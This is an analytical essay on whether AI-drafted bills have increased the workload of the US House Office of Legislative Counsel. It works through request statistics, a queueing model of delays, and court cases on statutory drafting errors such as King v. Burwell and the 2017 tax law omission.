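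The claim that fixing a draft takes longer than writing one is also about particular models and ways of using them. An aide who typed one sentence into an old model and forwarded the result would have sent the office a very different draft from an aide who settled the policy first, gave a current model the text of the statute and explained each choice to the lawyer. Politico's sources may have seen mostly the first kind of draft, but the published accounts of the claim give no model version or prompt.

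The office could settle the question with a trial like METR's. For a sample of requests that arrive with an AI draft, one lawyer would receive the draft and the client's email, and another would receive only the email. Both would record their hours, and a third lawyer would check both bills for mistakes without knowing which was which. According to Lijo, METR's 246 tasks were enough to detect a difference of about 25 percent, and the gap between six hours and eight is larger than that. A sample of that size would be about 1 percent of the requests the office received in the first 13 months of this Congress. The trial would still take a lot of lawyers' time, because two would have to draft every bill and a third would have to read both versions.

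## Whether AI has increased the number of requests

AI could add to the office's workload by increasing the number of requests, even if each one took no longer than before. Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (2026) began by describing a "flood" of AI-generated proposals. Ari Hershowitz, who helped build the Comparative Print Suite, told Politico that the office's problem was "already at 10" and that AI would multiply it by 100, according to The Next Web. The office's own counts do not show an increase on that scale.

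### The 72 percent rise

Politico reported that requests had risen 72 percent. That figure comes from Burke's April 2025 testimony and covers only the first 60 days of the 119th Congress, which began in January 2025, but Gizmodo reported it as the rise for 2025. By March 2026 Burke had a count for the first 13 months, which showed a rise of 5.7 percent. The Next Web reported both figures. The middle row of this table is the 13-month totals minus those for the first 60 days.

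| Period | 118th Congress | 119th Congress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| Rest of the first 13 months | 18,708 | 17,616 | −6% |
| First 13 months | 21,979 | 23,239 | +5.7% |

After the first two months, the office received about 1,100 fewer requests than in the same part of the previous Congress. If the 72 percent increase had continued, the office would have received nearly 38,000 requests by early 2026 instead of 23,239.

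The subtraction works only if Burke counted requests the same way both times, and the office has called at least two different things requests. In 2020 Ballou reported an average of 38 "discrete drafts" per member for 2019. Ballou's 2024 table listed the same 38 as member requests. That table gives 58 per member for 2023, or about 25,000 for the whole House in a year, which is more than the 21,979 requests Burke counted over 13 months.

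Burke's two counts probably used the same method. For the 118th Congress, they work out to about 55 requests a day in the first 60 days and about 56 a day afterward, and a change of method would most likely have left a bigger gap. For the 119th Congress, the rate fell from 94 a day in the first 60 days to 52 a day afterward.

### The surge in early 2025

AI is not the obvious explanation for a surge that lasted two months. The House had not yet bought its Copilot licenses. Some aides already had their own ChatGPT accounts, but they are unlikely to have stopped using them in March.

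A simpler explanation is that a new Congress had just begun. Every bill that has not become law dies when a Congress ends, and a member who still wants it must introduce it again. If offices sent in their old bills promptly in January 2025, requests would have surged and then slowed in the spring. Republicans had also just gained control of the White House and both chambers, so members of the majority had reason to get their bills ready early.

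Burke's figures only partly fit this explanation. Requests in the first 60 days rose by 2,352, but the number of bills introduced rose by only 485, from 1,259 to 1,744. A member can usually reintroduce an old bill with few changes, so one might expect more of the extra requests to have become bills within the 60 days. Many of the others may have been waiting in the office's backlog, or been for amendments or new ideas that needed several drafts. Burke did not break the requests down by type.

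The fall after day 60 may have a separate cause, the government shutdown from October 1 to November 12, 2025. Many legislative branch activities had to stop when funding lapsed, although the House and Senate continued some of their work, according to the Congressional Research Service. At the previous Congress's pace, the office would have received about 2,400 requests in those 43 days. If the shutdown prevented a little under half of them, it would explain the whole shortfall of 1,100. If requests stopped completely, the pace on the remaining days was about 8 percent higher than in the previous Congress, so the pace outside the shutdown could have risen modestly despite the 6 percent fall.

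The comparison period was also interrupted, because the House went three weeks without a Speaker in October 2023, so 8 percent is a high estimate. The counts are still consistent with some growth due to AI after March 2025, but not with a very large increase.

In a March 2026 letter, BPC Action (2026), the advocacy affiliate of the Bipartisan Policy Center, told House appropriators that drafting requests had skyrocketed. It also cited *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Members therefore have more reason to spell out what they want in a bill's text. This would probably increase the length of bills and the difficulty of drafting them more than their number.

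### Growth before chatbots

The office's workload was rising quickly long before people could use chatbots to draft bills. The table combines figures from Burke and from Ballou's April 2022 testimony. Ballou had drafting totals for only the first year of the 117th Congress.

| Congress | Bills introduced in the House | Bills the office drafted | Amendments the office drafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113th (2013–2014) | 5,893 | 18,486 | 12,612 |
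| 114th (2015–2016) | 6,536 | 22,131 | 14,682 |
| 115th (2017–2018) | 7,401 | 24,736 | 15,675 |
| 116th (2019–2020) | 9,067 | 29,414 | 16,201 |
| 117th (2021–2022) | 9,709 | n/a | n/a |
| 118th (2023–2024) | 10,564 | 30,494 | 21,484 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT about five weeks before the 118th Congress began. By then, almost four-fifths of the rise in introduced bills since the 114th Congress had happened. The office drafted 59 percent more bills in the 116th Congress than in the 113th, but less than 4 percent more in the 118th than in the 116th. If chatbots led members to request more bills in 2023 and 2024, the effect was too small to stand out.

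Amendments, by contrast, grew mostly after the 116th Congress, with the largest jump on record in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. The office drafted 12,914 amendments that year, compared with 10,599 in 2021. Ballou pointed to spending bills, to which members proposed 2,728 floor amendments in 2023, compared with 1,986 in 2017 and 2018 combined. Members also filed more than 1,600 amendments to the annual defense bill in 2023 and 1,387 in 2024. Members file floor amendments when a bill is heading for the floor, so these numbers depend heavily on the House's schedule. In the testimony, Ballou discussed AI only as something the office was trying to understand, not as a source of work. Still, an amendment is short and an aide can easily ask a chatbot for one, so if AI has raised any of the office's counts, it is most likely the amendment count.

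Changes in House rules can also greatly affect how many bills members introduce. According to Burke, the 118th Congress was the first since 1977 in which members introduced more than 10,000 House bills. In 1977, limits on the number of cosponsors led members to introduce many duplicates.

### Bill numbers up to May 2026

Burke's latest count of requests stops at about the end of January 2026, the month the House opened Copilot to members' offices generally. Shortly before, 150 of those offices had licenses, according to a hearing record of the House Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation. The count therefore ends just as access to AI widened, and more than six months before Politico's article.

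The House numbers its bills in order, so the number on any dated bill shows how many the House had introduced by then. The last bill of the 118th Congress was H.R. 10564, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025), which matches Burke's total. Bill numbers also give some indication of the office's workload, because the heads of the House and Senate drafting offices once estimated that their offices handled about 98 percent of all legislation, as reported in Roll Call's *More Bills, More Lawyers for Leg. Offices* (2007).

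The current Congress reached H.R. 9010 on May 22, 2026. The previous Congress reached H.R. 8772 on June 17, 2024, the date of the House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2025* (2024). It reached H.R. 9029 on July 12, when the committee issued *Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies* (2024). So the current Congress was about seven weeks ahead.

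Most of that lead seems to date from the surge in early 2025. Judging by the two dates in 2024, members were then introducing about ten bills a day. Counting back at that rate puts the previous Congress at roughly 8,500 bills at the point in its term when the current one reached 9,010, a lead of about 500 for the current Congress. It was already 485 ahead after 60 days. Over the next 15 months, while AI models improved a great deal, members introduced bills at almost the same pace as their predecessors.

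This is a rough estimate, and it doesn't rule out a rise in requests since January. The office drafts nearly three bills for every one a member introduces. An aide could send in five AI drafts on rural clinics, and the member might introduce one or none of them.

### Decker's study of AI in the Congressional Record

A direct test would be to check whether members who use AI produce more bills. To do this, Decker (*Who Uses AI in Congress?*, 2026) ran the Congressional Record and the full text of every bill proposed in the 118th and 119th Congresses through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text.

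In the most recent three months of the data, Pangram classified 25 percent of the documents submitted to the Congressional Record as AI-generated. Most of these were in the extensions of remarks, where members place congratulations, tributes and commentary that they never deliver aloud. AI had largely written 26 percent of the extensions but only about 3 percent of floor speeches. Including speeches written with substantial AI help almost doubled the apparent use. House members used AI more than senators did.

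Members who used AI did not introduce more bills once Decker controlled for how many they had introduced before. This control matters because an energetic office may write more bills and also adopt new tools sooner. The post gives no margin of error, so it is hard to tell whether Decker found good evidence of no effect or couldn't detect a small one.

Decker also corrected the post's finding that staff carried their AI use with them when they changed offices. The analysis had not accounted for the general rise in AI use over time, so staff who moved appeared to cause growth that was happening everywhere. After the correction, there was no evidence for the finding, although the post's introduction still includes the original claim. The error does not affect the count of bills, but Decker describes the work as a first pass toward a paper.

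A reader from the POPVOX Foundation objected in the comments to measuring productivity by bills introduced, since AI might instead change the quality of legislation, oversight of the executive branch or casework for constituents. The reader also noted that the House's version of Copilot sometimes blocks output it flags as political, which could affect who uses it and for what. Another commenter doubted that Pangram deserves its reputation for never mistaking human writing for AI.

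Decker examined bills after the office had finished with them, which is the larger problem with using the result to judge the office's workload. If an aide sends in a chatbot's draft and a lawyer rewrites it, the published bill may show little trace of AI, even though this rewriting is exactly what Politico's sources complained about. The detector would be more likely to catch AI text that the office had barely changed. Decker's result is good evidence that AI has not led to a flood of introduced bills, but very weak evidence of how many AI drafts the office receives.

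### How the same number of requests can mean more work

Ballou warned appropriators in March 2020 that request counts are a poor measure of workload, because some drafts need little more than formatting while others take teams of experienced attorneys months. Putting a member's own text into bill format, which a paralegal can do with little attorney supervision, may add as much to the count as rewriting the Medicare statute.

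The office's measures can move in opposite directions. Between 2021 and 2023, emails to its front office fell from 13,854 to 12,839, while the number of drafts the office prepared rose from 29,821 to 33,321.

The office could be busier even if it receives fewer requests. Suppose, using the invented hours from the previous section, that it used to receive 1,000 requests in some period and spent six hours on each, or 6,000 hours in all. It now receives 940, a fall of 6 percent, but some come with a poor AI draft and take eight hours. The total workload would exceed 6,000 hours if more than 180 of the 940 requests, about a fifth, came with such a draft.

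AI would have this effect only if it increased the share of requests that arrive with text instead of an idea. As head of the office, Ballou told appropriators in 2020 that it "often takes much longer" to review, analyze and rebuild a draft from an outside group than to draft from scratch. His on-the-record statement, made more than two years before ChatGPT, is nearly the same as the adviser's 2026 claim to Politico about AI drafts. It makes the adviser's claim more believable, but only as a claim about outside drafts in general.

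The number of versions is a better measure of the office's workload than the number of requests, though the office has left it out of its testimony in recent years. In 2019 the office prepared 85,909 versions of 26,928 separate drafts, an average of 3.2 each. Versions had increased by 17 percent in two years and drafts by 10 percent, so each draft was already going through more revisions on average. Ballou told appropriators that several versions are a healthy sign of a client refining a policy, but that too many suggest a client who cannot settle on one. If AI drafts contain many choices that nobody made, the number of versions per request should have risen since 2023, even though the number of requests stayed nearly flat.

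A yearly total also doesn't show when requests arrived. In early 2025 the office received 2,352 more requests in 60 days than it had two years earlier, while it was still training many of the lawyers who would handle them. A surge like that can leave a backlog for months after requests return to normal, and a lawyer working through it in the summer would feel overloaded whatever the annual total.

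## Whether drafting errors delay bills or lead to lawsuits

According to The New Voice of Ukraine, Politico's sources warned that heavy revisions to AI drafts could delay legislation and that misquoted statutes or flawed definitions could lead to lawsuits. (The same article misattributes Norma Torres's remark about chatbots to the Justice Department, so it is not a reliable guide to Politico's exact words.) A bill would be delayed by the time lawyers spend catching mistakes in it or in other drafts, whereas a lawsuit would require a mistake that nobody caught.

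### How a little extra work can mean a long wait

Suppose that a team of the office's lawyers can finish 10 requests a week and receives 8. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Each request takes a tenth of a week to work on, but requests do not arrive evenly, so some have to wait behind others. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time from a request's arrival to its completion is

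> *s* / (1 − *a* × *s*)

where *s* is the average working time per request, in weeks, and *a* is the number of requests that arrive each week. With *s* at 0.1 and *a* at 8, the answer is half a week, and four-fifths of that is waiting.

If a fifth of the requests come with AI drafts that take 50 percent longer, the average working time rises by only 10 percent, to 0.11 weeks, but the average time to completion nearly doubles, to about 0.9 weeks. The team has about three more hours of work in a 40-hour week, which reduces the share of time the lawyers have free to catch up after a busy spell from 20 percent to 12 percent.

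| Share of requests that take 50% longer | Share of the team's time in use | Average time to completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.5 weeks |
| One-fifth | 88% | 0.9 weeks |
| Two-fifths | 96% | 3 weeks |
| Half | 100% | The backlog keeps growing |

The delay would be small for a team with more free time. If the team received five requests a week instead of eight, and a fifth of drafts were still slow, average turnaround would rise from 0.2 weeks to 0.24.

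The model assumes that requests arrive at random, that most are short and a few very long, and that the team handles them one at a time in order of arrival. It also assumes that lawyers never work late and no client gives up. In practice, lawyers can stay late before a markup, which shortens the wait, and requests can come in surges, as in early 2025, which lengthens it. The office has not published how busy its teams are or how long clients wait, so outsiders can't tell where it falls in the table. The health finance team probably had little free time in the year when three attorneys served the whole House.

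### Who waits

The office gives priority to legislation that is about to move. Suppose three of the eight weekly requests are urgent and go ahead of the rest, but lawyers finish any draft they have started before taking the next one. If no drafts are slow, an urgent request waits about half a working day before a lawyer begins, and an ordinary one waits about three days. If a fifth of each kind are slow, the urgent request still waits less than a day, but the ordinary one waits six days.

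The rural clinics bill, which its sponsor has not yet introduced, would be among the ordinary requests, so it would wait the six days even if the aide had not used a chatbot. An aide who sends in a careless AI draft therefore delays the bills of clients further back in the line as well as their own.

A delay of a few days would do little harm to most bills, because a Congress lasts two years and a member can usually introduce a bill a week later. Delays are more likely to harm amendments, which often have a filing deadline. A member who misses the deadline for amending the annual defense bill may have to wait a year for the next defense bill.

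The Next Web, which has one of the fullest accounts of Politico's article, names no bill delayed by an AI draft. Such a delay would be hard to spot from outside, because clients can see that the office is slow but not whose draft a lawyer was repairing, and the office cannot tell one client about another's request. The warning about delays is plausible for any team already close to its limit, but it is so far unconfirmed.

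The lawyers could also check each draft less closely, which would get bills to clients sooner but leave more mistakes in them.

### When a law misquotes the law it amends

Suppose the clinics bill became law with its instruction to replace "$50,000" with "$75,000", although an earlier Congress had already raised the figure to $60,000. The agency might keep paying up to $60,000 per clinic, while a state might argue that Congress obviously meant to raise the limit to $75,000. For a state with 200 clinics, the difference would be $3 million a year, enough to justify a lawsuit. The editors of the United States Code would have to print one of the figures, but their choice would not settle the dispute, because title 42 is only a compilation of statutes.

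A misquotation can also make an amendment ambiguous. If subsection (a) used "$50,000" for both the grant and the fine for misusing it, an instruction to strike "$50,000" might apply to either or both.

Many drafting errors never reach a court because they harm no one. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, has three sections numbered 1563, as the Supreme Court pointed out in a case about a far more consequential phrase in the same law. Readers can tell the three sections apart by what they cover.

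When someone sues over a statute, judges start with its text. They must enforce plain language, though they may need to read the rest of the statute to decide whether it is plain. They will correct an obvious slip, but they disagree about what to do when a mistake is only likely. Stevens (2004), in *Lamie v. United States Trustee*, discussed a 1994 amendment to bankruptcy law that had dropped debtors' attorneys from the list of people a court could pay out of a bankrupt's estate. A leading legal treatise considered the omission a drafting error. The majority acknowledged that view and applied the text anyway. Justice Stevens and two colleagues agreed with the result, but they thought a plausible mistake of this kind obliged the Court to look at the law's history in Congress.

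### What a court can repair

Human drafters made the best-documented mistakes, and those cases give some idea of which errors in an AI draft a court might put right.

Misplaced punctuation is among the easier drafting errors to deal with. In 1916 Congress let national banks in places with no more than 5,000 people sell insurance. The paragraph granting this power was inside quotation marks that, taken literally, placed it in an older banking statute. Congress rewrote that part of the older statute in 1918 and left the paragraph out, so if the punctuation was right, Congress had repealed the banks' new power after two years.

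For decades officials disagreed about whether the provision existed. The Code's editors dropped it in 1952, with a note that Congress had repealed it in 1918. Congress nevertheless amended it in 1982. Four years later a federal regulator relied on it to let a bank sell insurance to customers nationwide from a branch in Banks, Oregon, population 489. Insurance agents sued, but they did not argue that Congress had repealed the provision until an appeals court raised the question. The court decided that Congress had.

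The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *United States National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents of America* (1993). Apart from the quotation marks, all the evidence in the 1916 act suggested that the paragraph belonged in the Federal Reserve Act. The 1916 act's title and opening words mentioned only the Federal Reserve Act, and a neighboring paragraph referred to powers under "this Act" that only the Federal Reserve Act granted. The Court blamed a "simple scrivener's error" by someone "unfamiliar with the law's object and design", and it read the statute as though the marks were in the right place.

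A chatbot could easily make the same mistake in amending language. The justices could repair the 1916 act because the rest of it was consistent, and a court might do the same for an AI draft with one misplaced quotation mark. If the draft's title, definitions and cross-references were also unreliable, the court would have much less to go on.

A disputed phrase in the Affordable Care Act led to the Supreme Court case *King v. Burwell* (2015). The act offered tax credits to help people buy health insurance, but a person's credit depended on buying a plan through "an Exchange established by the State". An exchange is a marketplace for insurance, and the federal government set one up where a state did not. Four Virginians who did not want insurance argued that they could not get the credit because their state's exchange was federal. Without the credit, insurance would cost them more than 8 percent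 of their income, which would exempt them from the law's requirement to buy it.

The Affordable Care Act defined "State" as each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, so the ordinary meaning of the words supported the challengers' reading. Two federal appeals courts reached opposite results on the same day. According to Brookings' *King v. Burwell*, an estimated 6.4 million people in 34 states would have lost their subsidies if the challengers had won.

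The challengers lost by six votes to three. The Supreme Court noted that where a state had no exchange, the act required the federal government to set up "such Exchange", which suggested that state and federal exchanges were equivalent. The act also required every exchange to publicize the credits, which would make little sense if about two-thirds of them had none to offer. Most importantly, withholding the credits could have wrecked the insurance markets in states with federal exchanges, and the majority did not believe Congress had meant to do that. In dissent, Justice Scalia wrote that "Words no longer have meaning" if a federal exchange counts as one established by a state, as Ogletree Deakins reported.

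*King* is the closest of these cases to the flawed definitions that worried Politico's sources. It also suggests why a court might not correct such a definition. The majority departed from the most natural reading because that reading threatened to defeat the whole law. A clinics program that excludes tribal governments would still work for everyone else, so a judge would not have that reason to add them.

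The agency that runs the program also cannot be sure of fixing the definition itself. In *King*, the IRS had already issued a rule making the credits available on every exchange, but the justices still decided the question for themselves. Courts have done so routinely since *Loper Bright*, and they could also review a generous regulation about tribal clinics.

### What only Congress can repair

A court can do least when a law is missing necessary words. In 2017 Congress passed a large tax law that merged several categories of improvements to commercial buildings, such as new lighting in a shop or new windows in a restaurant. The House and Senate negotiators' report on the bill described a 15-year period for deducting their cost. The enacted text did not give the merged category a 15-year period, so the general 39-year period for commercial buildings applied. The omission also made these improvements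 ineligible for a new rule that let companies deduct the full cost at once, because the rule covered only assets with a period of 20 years or less.

A restaurant chain that spent $10 million on such improvements and paid the 21 percent corporate rate would have cut its first-year tax by $2.1 million if it could have deducted everything at once. Spread evenly over 39 years, the deduction saved about $54,000 in a full year. The chain would eventually get the rest but could not spend it in the meantime. Many smaller businesses avoided the problem through a separate allowance of up to $1 million. Accounting Today's *Tax Strategy* noted that some tenants were worse off than before the law, because they had previously qualified for the 15-year period.

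The Congressional Research Service's *Qualified Improvement Property and the 2017 Tax Revision (P.L. 115-97)* (2019) says it is unclear why the words were missing. The negotiators' report was good evidence of their intent, but Congress had not enacted it. To correct the omission, judges would have had to add a new item to the tax code, whereas in *King* they had a phrase to interpret.

Congress therefore had to fix the error itself, which took more than two years. In August 2018 several Republican senators told the Treasury Department that the text did not match what Congress had intended, the Tax Foundation reported. The following January Rep. Kevin Brady released a draft corrections bill, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). Another bill to fix the error never left committee, and industry groups warned that real estate businesses would put off investments, according to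 Hodgson Russ, a law firm.

Hardly anyone seems to have defended the mistake on its merits, but the correction was delayed because Republicans had passed the law on their own. Bisnow, a real estate news outlet, quoted a commentator named Elias as saying that Democrats were mostly unwilling to allow fixes to a Republican bill, just as Republicans had mostly refused to fix the Affordable Care Act. The correction passed in March 2020 as part of the first large pandemic relief law, *Public Law 116–136* (2020). The correction's central change adds "any qualified improvement property" to a list.

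Congress made the correction apply as if it had been in the 2017 law. That helped the businesses but created more paperwork, because many had already filed tax returns under the wrong rule. In April 2020, the IRS issued guidance on how to change the deductions for 2018 through 2020, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

An AI draft that leaves tribal governments out of its definition of "State" would contain the same kind of error. Tribal clinics would be in a weaker position than the restaurants, which had a congressional report supporting them and a well-funded industry lobbying for them. If the member had never considered the clinics, there might be no record of any intent to include them.

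A commentator on SCOTUSblog objected to *King*, arguing that judges who fix flawed laws encourage Congress to draft carelessly. That is possible, but an aide who sends a chatbot's bill to the office is probably not thinking about how a court might read it ten years later. The 2017 error is also a reason not to rely on a later fix, since the affected businesses got one only because of the pandemic.

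### The checks between a draft and a law

Most bills never become law, so most of their mistakes do no damage. The bills that do become law normally go through several groups of people beforehand who could notice an error.

| Who checks | What they can catch | When the check is weak |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor's staff | A bill that does not do what the member wants | A chatbot made the policy choices |
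| The office's lawyers | Wrong citations, amendments that do not work, questions nobody has settled | The client chooses the formatting-only track or goes around the office |
| The committee | Unwanted effects on existing law and on the people covered | The text arrives later, as a floor amendment |
| The other chamber | Anything the first chamber missed | Leaders want the same text passed quickly |
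| The negotiators who settle the final version | Gaps between what they agreed and what they wrote | Few people see the text before the vote |

AI may weaken the first of these checks even when the text is good. According to Moon, Politico's sources said that staff who draft with AI are not forced to "learn the issue as deeply". The New Voice of Ukraine reported that people who introduce AI drafts often struggle to explain what outcome they want.

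Skipping legal review matters less if the bill later gets serious attention. A committee that wants to pass the clinics bill will probably send it to the office before the markup, even if the sponsor used the formatting-only track. If the committee approves the bill, the Ramseyer rule requires a comparison with current law, which is another chance to notice a mistake.

Text added late to a larger bill misses much of this review. A floor amendment has no markup of its own, and members may have only a few days to read hundreds of them. In the rush before the defense bill, the lawyer who checks an amendment may not know defense law. If an aide pastes a chatbot's faulty definition into such an amendment, the error goes through far fewer checks before becoming federal law than an error in a whole bill drafted with AI.

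Haste can weaken the checks on a major law as well. Wingfield (2015) noted in *Roberts sides with Supreme Court's liberal wing to uphold Obamacare subsidies* that the majority in *King* blamed the Affordable Care Act's poor drafting partly on Congress having written key parts behind closed doors. The majority also blamed reconciliation, which limits debate and amendments. Republicans used the same procedure for the 2017 tax law. The Republican Study Committee built its Byrd Bot for reconciliation too, so the best-known AI drafting tool in the House is meant for bills that leave relatively little time to find mistakes.

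The text is easy to correct only until the Speaker and the president of the Senate sign the final copy, called the enrolled bill. Courts treat that copy as the law Congress passed, but the Supreme Court said in the Oregon bank case that judges may still consider other evidence of what the words mean. A tribal clinic could therefore argue that "State" has a broader meaning than it seems to, but not that Congress voted for a different definition.

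Politico found no bill voted on in either chamber that had turned out to be entirely AI-written, according to The Next Web. This is mildly reassuring, but the finding does not rule out bills that were partly AI-written, such as one that a lawyer had half rewritten or one with a single AI-written amendment.

The lack of a known lawsuit over an AI draft is even weaker evidence, because drafting errors can take years to reach a court. The Supreme Court decided *King* five years after the Affordable Care Act became law, and it moved the quotation marks in the 1916 act 77 years after that act was passed.
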